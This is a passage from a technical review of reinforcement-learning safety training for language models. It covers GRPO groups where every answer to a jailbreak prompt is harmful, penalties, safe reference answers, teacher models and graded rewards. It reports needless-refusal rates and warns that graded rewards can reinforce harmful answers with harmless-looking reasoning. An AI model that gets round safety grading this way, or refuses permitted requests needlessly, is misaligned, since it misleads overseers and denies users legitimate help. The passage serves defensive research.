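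Studies from 2026 still find that ordinary critics are poor at tracking changes in value within an answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base on 64 mathematics prompts with eight answers each, at five points in training. They sampled 128 continuations from each of nine places in every answer to estimate the chance of success there. The PPO critic correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one solution, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose slightly. Their own critic, which adds up a contribution from each token, was right only 52.7% of the time on answers from a fixed model, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss function. Yet training with it raised the average mathematics score from 37.5%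 to 45.9%.

Chen, Dong and colleagues found in *Hista and Numca* (2026) that the critic's values often shrink towards the group average. Such a critic is little better than a per-prompt baseline, and at a low λ it is close to the constant-value critic in the earlier example. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Judged against 256 continuations, a PPO critic ranked about 78% of pairs of partial answers correctly at the last position tested. It was much worse at finding the best one, scoring about 15% on a scale where 0 is chance. A "privileged" critic, which is given information that the model doesn't have, reached 94% and 50% on the same two measures.

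None of these studies reports a critic's values on red-team prompts, so it is unknown how well critics separate openings that comply from openings that refuse. This may be easier than judging mathematics. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a critic's value tracked what the text appeared to say more than whether it was right. The value fell only once a contradiction became visible, which was later than the error itself. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is visible at once, so such a critic could handle plain refusals well. It would do worse on an attack that spreads a harmful request over innocent-looking steps, where the value might fall only after the model has given harmful help.

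Giving the critic privileged information could help with such attacks. *Le Critique* (2026) gives its critic a reference solution or the model's other graded answers. In safety training, the critic could instead see the plain harmful request behind each jailbreak, which Reflection AI already supplies to Beam's judge. It could then lower its value estimate as soon as the model began to comply. But it would also predict failure before the model began to answer, so harmful answers to a reliable jailbreak would lose most of their penalty from the first time the prompt appeared in training.

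## What a model can learn when every sampled answer is harmful

When all eight sampled answers to a prompt are harmful, the model has no safe answer among them to imitate. Training can still penalize the harmful answers, or it can add a safe answer from another source. Most of the evidence on penalties comes from mathematics, where the equivalent case is a group of solutions that are all wrong.

### What a penalty on the whole group adds

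Suppose the program subtracts the group mean as usual, but also gives every answer in an all-harmful group an advantage of −1. Unlike subtracting a baseline, this penalty changes the expected gradient. A harmful answer gets the penalty only if the other G − 1 answers are harmful too, which happens with probability h^(G−1). The penalty therefore adds h^(G−1) times the full gradient, meaning the gradient that the plain rewards would give without a baseline. Mixed groups already supply (G − 1)/G of the full gradient. The table gives both amounts for groups of eight, as multiples of the full gradient.

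| Harm rate h | From mixed groups | From penalized all-harmful groups | Total, compared with no extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.008 | 1.01 times |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.478 | 1.5 times |
| 0.99 | 0.875 | 0.932 | 2.1 times |
| 0.999 | 0.875 | 0.993 | 2.1 times |

So a model can learn from all-harmful groups, and doing so gives more weight to the prompts that most often draw harmful answers. But in a yes-or-no choice, the extra penalty only narrows the gap between the expected gradients at h = 0.5 and h = 0.99 from 25-fold to about 12-fold. It also brings back the noise that the baseline had removed.

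In mathematics, that noise may hurt more than the signal helps. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sampled four solutions per problem and rewarded correct ones with 1 and wrong ones with −1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain REINFORCE without a baseline averaged 53.9% across three tests, and GRPO averaged 56.3%. A version of REINFORCE that drops problems whose four solutions are all correct or all wrong averaged 56.4%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the three methods averaged 24.2%, 28.4% and 28.5%, respectively.

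Xiong and colleagues then changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model. Dropping the all-wrong groups raised the training reward most, while dropping the all-correct groups did little. They conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it discards all-wrong groups, whose gradients they describe as noisy and misleading.

Plain REINFORCE loses part of its expected gradient when it ignores those groups. On a problem that the model gets wrong 99% of the time, half of the expected gradient comes from wrong solutions, and nearly all of that half comes from all-wrong groups. The reduction in noise must have outweighed this loss. The loss would be much larger with safety rewards of 0 and −1, because safe answers then contribute nothing. At h = 0.99, dropping all-harmful groups of eight would remove 93% of the gradient. This experiment therefore doesn't justify dropping all-harmful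 groups when a developer uses a fixed penalty without a baseline.

The explanation also doesn't fit the results of REINFORCE when the only change is subtracting the mean reward for each problem. This sets every advantage in an all-wrong group to zero, so it should help as much as dropping the group. But it did not raise the training reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. The variant that dropped unanimous groups and kept the raw rewards of 1 and −1 in mixed groups did better. Something about how training treats mixed groups must also matter, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

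Penalties may also help by keeping the model's answers varied. Xiong and colleagues also trained a model only on its correct solutions, and it scored 56.1% on the Qwen tests, almost as much as GRPO. It learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but then its solutions became too uniform and GRPO overtook it. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites an opposite experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues gave wrong solutions a reward of −1 and correct ones 0, which is mathematically equivalent to a fixed penalty. This method could beat standard ones when the model had many attempts at each problem and needed only one success.

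### Penalizing confident mistakes more

Feng and colleagues got better results from all-wrong groups by making the penalties unequal. Their method, LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), penalizes a wrong solution more heavily if the model was confident in it. They start from a reward model that learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and show that its training gradient contains a term that GRPO lacks. The term acts like a reward for wrong solutions of

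−π / (D − π)

Here π is the probability that the model gives the solution, and D measures how hard the problem is. D is 1 if only one solution is correct and smaller if many are.

The probability of a whole solution depends mostly on its length, so LENS measures confidence by the average probability per token (a geometric mean). When every solution in a group is wrong, it sets D to twice the highest confidence in the group. It then divides each penalty by the group size, subtracts the group mean and multiplies the result by 0.25. In a group of 16 where half of the solutions have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.8, the more confident solutions get an advantage of about −0.0016 and the others get about +0.0016. These advantages are hundreds of times smaller in magnitude than the penalty of 1 in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

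Even with 16 solutions per problem, nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early on when Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and about 35% still were at the end. GRPO solved 56.9% of the test problems. Using LENS only in all-wrong groups raised this to 58.1%, and using it everywhere raised it to 58.6%, though each method was run only once. With different training data and two runs, LENS raised the Llama model's score from 54.1% to 56.6% and Qwen-2.5-3B's from 67.1% to 68.6%.

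The two sets of results are compatible, because a large, equal penalty on every wrong solution seems to hurt, while small differences between the penalties can help. But the way LENS helps may not carry over to safety. Because the program subtracts the group mean, the less confident half of the wrong solutions get positive advantages, and training makes them more likely. In mathematics this exploration is useful, since an unusual approach may lead to the right answer. On a jailbreak prompt it would make unusual harmful answers more common, which resembles the unsafe diversification that Chen and colleagues warn about.

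Safety training also has a different goal. LENS raised the share of problems that the Llama model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 72.7% to 75.3%. But an attacker with 16 attempts needs only one to succeed, so a safe model has to respond safely all 16 times.

Later tests of related methods have had mixed results. RL-ZVP gives answers in unanimous groups a signal whose size depends on how uncertain the model was at each token. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, compared it with GRPO on three models. In mathematics, RL-ZVP scored lower on all three, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. In programming, it matched GRPO on one model and beat it by 4.0 and 5.6 points on the other two.

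NGRPO takes a simpler approach and adds an imaginary answer with the best possible reward when it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation. For eight harmful answers, the mean is then −0.89 instead of −1, and each answer gets the same small penalty, an advantage of about −0.35. In the yes-or-no choice at h = 0.99, this would increase GRPO's average update by only about an eighth.

### Where the lost probability goes

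A penalty makes a model safer only if the probability it removes moves to safe answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues reported a case where it moved to harmful ones. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Because the two were similar, lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other, and harmful answers gained the lost probability. They called this effect likelihood displacement.

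The same effect could help when every answer in a group is harmful. The answers most similar to the penalized ones are probably harmful too, so a penalty on one may lower the probability of them all. The earlier example with three possible answers doesn't include this effect, because each answer there has its own independent score. How much the effect helps would depend on how similar the harmful answers are to each other and how different they are from a refusal.

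Another reason to expect penalties to work better in safety training than in mathematics is that most chat models have already had some refusal training. When such a model becomes less likely to comply with a jailbreak, a refusal may well be its next most likely response. In mathematics, a model can get a problem wrong in many ways, so if it never finds the solution, the probability it loses on one wrong answer will mostly go to other wrong answers. A model with little safety training is closer to the mathematical case.

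### Supplying safe reference answers

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on safety. Their method, Beacon, adds a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt during GRPO training. The references came from *THINKSAFE*, which has a model generate its own safe answers and then trains the model on them with supervised learning alone. The table compares methods on Qwen3-8B. The first two result columns are harm rates, and the third is the rate of needless refusals on XSTest. The average error also includes harm on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

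| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Needless refusals | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 15.5% |
| NGRPO | 27.1% | 32.3% | 2.4% | 16.1% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| *THINKSAFE* | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

The penalty in NGRPO made no clear difference to safety. NGRPO did slightly better than GRPO on HarmBench and slightly worse on WildJailbreak, as one might expect from such a small penalty. This is the only one of these studies that directly tests how penalizing groups of entirely harmful answers affects safety, and it doesn't show what a larger penalty would do.

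On each harmful prompt, Beacon raises the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer, including its reasoning. In the yes-or-no choice at h = 0.99, one such step lowers the score z by 0.99η. A GRPO group of eight usually leaves z unchanged, and lowers it by about 0.026η on average. The reference answer therefore lowers z by nearly forty times the GRPO average, and does so every time the prompt is used.

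The *THINKSAFE* row is the most informative comparison. It uses the same training data and the same kind of safe answers as Beacon, but no reinforcement learning, and its average error is only 4.5%. Supervised training alone can therefore produce most of the improvement over GRPO. Supervised training followed by GRPO did much worse, at 12.5%, which is strange given that result. Chen and colleagues don't describe the supervised examples used for that row. They also report the same harm rate for it on two different tests, 23.24%, which may be a copying error.

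A refusal is easier to supply than a correct proof, since one stock sentence works for almost any harmful request. But stock refusals make poor training data. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that trains on direct refusals, which lowered Qwen3-8B's harm rate on HarmBench only to 24.4% and raised its rate of needless refusals from 0.4% to 37.6%. A useful reference has to show the model why a particular request calls for a refusal, so that it learns more than just to refuse.

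Beacon's results were weaker on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the 7B version, the harm rate on HarmBench was 31% with Beacon and 32% with GRPO. On the 8B version, it was slightly higher with Beacon, at 21% against 19%. Beacon was still much better on WildJailbreak, with harm rates of 17% against 37% on the 7B model and 3% against 12% on the 8B model. GRPO also had a needless refusal rate of 25.6% on the 8B model, compared with 0.4% for Beacon, so some of its apparent safety was general caution.

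Optimized attacks gave a similar ranking. Chen and colleagues ran four automated attack methods on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on average against Beacon, 6.6% against *THINKSAFE* and 11.8% against GRPO.

### Which parts of the method matter

Besides adding reference answers, Beacon filters the answers in each group. It pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, and keeps only the three quarters of pairs with the largest gap in advantage. It also scores answers to harmless prompts on usefulness and honesty as well as safety, and applies an additional KL penalty to those prompts only, so that the model keeps its original behaviour on them. Chen and colleagues removed these parts in different combinations on Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the share of safe answers among the samples for harmful prompts.

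| Parts used | Average error | Needless refusals | Safe samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.2% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Filter and references | 2.4% | 14.4% | 50% |
| References and protections | 5.4% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Filter and protections | 4.7% | 1.6% | 50% |
| All parts | 1.9% | 1.2% | 51% |

The averages in this table are not all comparable. The second row's average of 2.4% must leave out needless refusals, because a rate of 14.4% would add 3.6 points by itself if refusals made up a quarter of the average, as they do in the main comparison. The complete method's average of 1.9% includes them. Its average error on the three tests of harm alone is 2.1%, so the gap between the two rows is smaller than it looks.

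Chen and colleagues emphasize the first two rows, where adding references doubles the share of safe samples and halves the error. But half of the samples in the fourth row are also safe, and that row has no references either. Its average error is 4.7%, compared with 15.5% for GRPO. Leaving out the references therefore loses about 3 points of a total improvement of nearly 14.

Surprisingly, the filter alone cuts the error from 15.5% to 5.2%. It can't recover a signal from a silent group, because every answer it keeps there still has an advantage of zero. In a group with one safe answer and seven harmful ones, it drops two of the harmful answers. The safe answer still has an advantage of +2.65, and five harmful answers, instead of seven, have −0.38 each. That moves the update slightly further towards the safe answer, but it hardly seems enough to cut the error by two thirds.

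A change of reward might explain more of the improvement. Beacon's reward model gives continuous scores, so few groups are completely silent. The preliminary study that found half of all groups silent used yes-or-no rewards. Chen and colleagues don't state which kind their GRPO baseline used in the main comparison. If it used yes-or-no rewards, part of the improvement they credit to the filter could come from the switch to continuous scores.

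Adding the references to the filter also made the model more cautious, raising needless refusals from 10.2% to 14.4%. Both protections were needed to undo this, since with only one the rate was 6.6% or 7.8%.

### Borrowing answers from a teacher

In mathematics and programming, a stronger model can serve as the reference. Han and colleagues had a teacher model help a student, but only on problems where all eight of the student's attempts failed. They first had the teacher score each token of the failed attempts. Most of these scores were negative, especially on all-wrong problems, so the student learned what to avoid without seeing what to do instead, as it would with a penalty.

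They then added correct solutions that the teacher had written in advance. The table shows how Qwen3-1.7B's average score on four mathematics tests changed with each addition.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% |
| Adding teacher scores on all-wrong problems | 51.4% |
| Trusting the teacher more on problems it solves reliably | 52.7% |
| Scoring only the most informative tokens | 53.2% |
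| Adding the teacher's correct solutions | 55.4% |

The correct solutions brought the largest single gain, but they worked well only with the other parts. A separate method that simply combines GRPO with supervised training on correct solutions reached only 52.5%.

The extra computation was moderate because the teacher helped only with all-wrong groups. With Qwen2.5-3B as the student, these made up about 16% of groups at first and became rarer as the student improved. For safety training, the teacher could be any model that refuses jailbreaks well. It would also have to help well with harmless requests, or the student would copy its excessive caution. Han and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, so their results don't show how often the student would refuse needlessly.

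### A safety instruction used only during training

A developer can also get safe answers from the model itself by telling it to be careful. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put a safety instruction in front of every prompt during training and removed it for testing. They reasoned that a model may fail every time on a difficult prompt, leaving nothing to compare, so they used the instruction to produce some safe answers.

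How well this works for GRPO depends on how far the instruction lowers the harm rate, h. If h drops from 0.99 to 0.5, almost every group contains both harmful and safe answers. But if h drops to 0.01, nearly every answer is safe, and as many groups as before have no mix of answers and so give no learning signal.

GRPO may have failed for Latif and colleagues because too many groups contained only safe answers. Their model, VibeThinker-3B, gave unsafe answers to 15.4% of harmful test requests before training. After GRPO on 30 prompts the rate was 21.3%, and they concluded that the model had learned nothing useful from them. With 1,000 prompts it was 15.2%, still no real improvement. Latif and colleagues suggest that the instruction led to many groups of eight refusals, and many groups of eight equally helpful answers to harmless requests, neither of which provides a signal. Training visited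 each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, so the few prompts that still gave mixed groups would have dominated the updates. But Latif and colleagues did not report how many groups gave no signal, and they say their explanation is not a measurement. The failure therefore isn't evidence that all-harmful groups hold GRPO back.

Their own method, ESPG, did better. It uses evolution strategies, which train a model without gradients. At each step, ESPG makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scores each copy on ten prompts, and moves the model towards the copies that scored best. A further term pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. Because ESPG compares copies of the model instead of answers to one prompt, a prompt can provide a signal even if no single copy gives both safe and harmful answers to it. With 30 training prompts, ESPG reduced the rate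 of unsafe answers from 15.4% to 9.9%.

This doesn't establish how much the instruction helped. The model trained with GRPO had the same instruction and got the highest average reward during training, but it was no safer once the instruction was removed. It may have only become better at following the instruction, because the updates changed the probability of answers to prompts that included it. Latif and colleagues also started a run without the instruction, but they report only its first 50 updates, after which 16.3% of the model's answers were unsafe. The ESPG model they tested was trained for 150 updates.

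Latif and colleagues did not measure needless refusals. They tested 32 harmless requests, but the judge counted a refusal as safe, and 15 of the requests were also in the ESPG training set. The model solved 93.0% of math problems before training and 92.5% after ESPG. After GRPO it solved 88.0%, partly because it left more answers unfinished.

Sampling more answers requires no instruction, teacher or reference, but it takes a lot of computation when the harm rate h is high. At h = 0.99, a group needs about 460 answers for a 99% chance of including a safe one. If an instruction lowers h to 0.5, eight answers are enough. The safe answers in a larger group come from the model itself, under the same prompt it will receive in use, so improvements don't have to carry over from a different prompt. None of these studies measured how group size affects needless refusals.

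### Graded rewards

A graded reward lets training compare harmful answers with each other, so it can provide a signal even when no answer is safe. In the reward that Latif and colleagues use for harmful requests, a judge grades both the answer and the reasoning before it from 1 (no harmful help) to 5 (complete harmful help). The reward is

0.75 · (5 − answer grade)/4 + 0.25 · (5 − reasoning grade)/4

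A clean refusal earns 1 and a fully harmful response earns 0. For harmless requests, the judge grades helpfulness instead, which discourages needless refusals.

Suppose all eight responses to a jailbreak contain fully harmful reasoning. Seven give complete help and are graded 5, and one gives vague, partial help and is graded 3. The seven get a reward of 0 and the partial answer gets 0.375. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the partial answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. A group with one refusal and seven harmful answers would have the same advantages, so GRPO reinforces the partial answer as strongly as it would reinforce that refusal.

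That can still be progress, because partial answers become more common, and a refusal will score above them if the model eventually samples one. If it never does, training settles on partial answers that are still harmful. Grading the reasoning adds another risk. If all eight answers give complete harmful help and only one follows harmless-looking reasoning, that response earns 0.25 and the others earn 0. It then gets the +2.65 advantage, so training reinforces a fully harmful answer whose reasoning looks harmless.

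Including a reference refusal in the comparison would reduce the problem. Adding one clean refusal, with a reward of 1, to the group with the partial answer would give the refusal an advantage of +2.63 and lower the partial answer's advantage from +2.65 to +0.69. Training would still reinforce the partial answer slightly, but it would reinforce the refusal much more.
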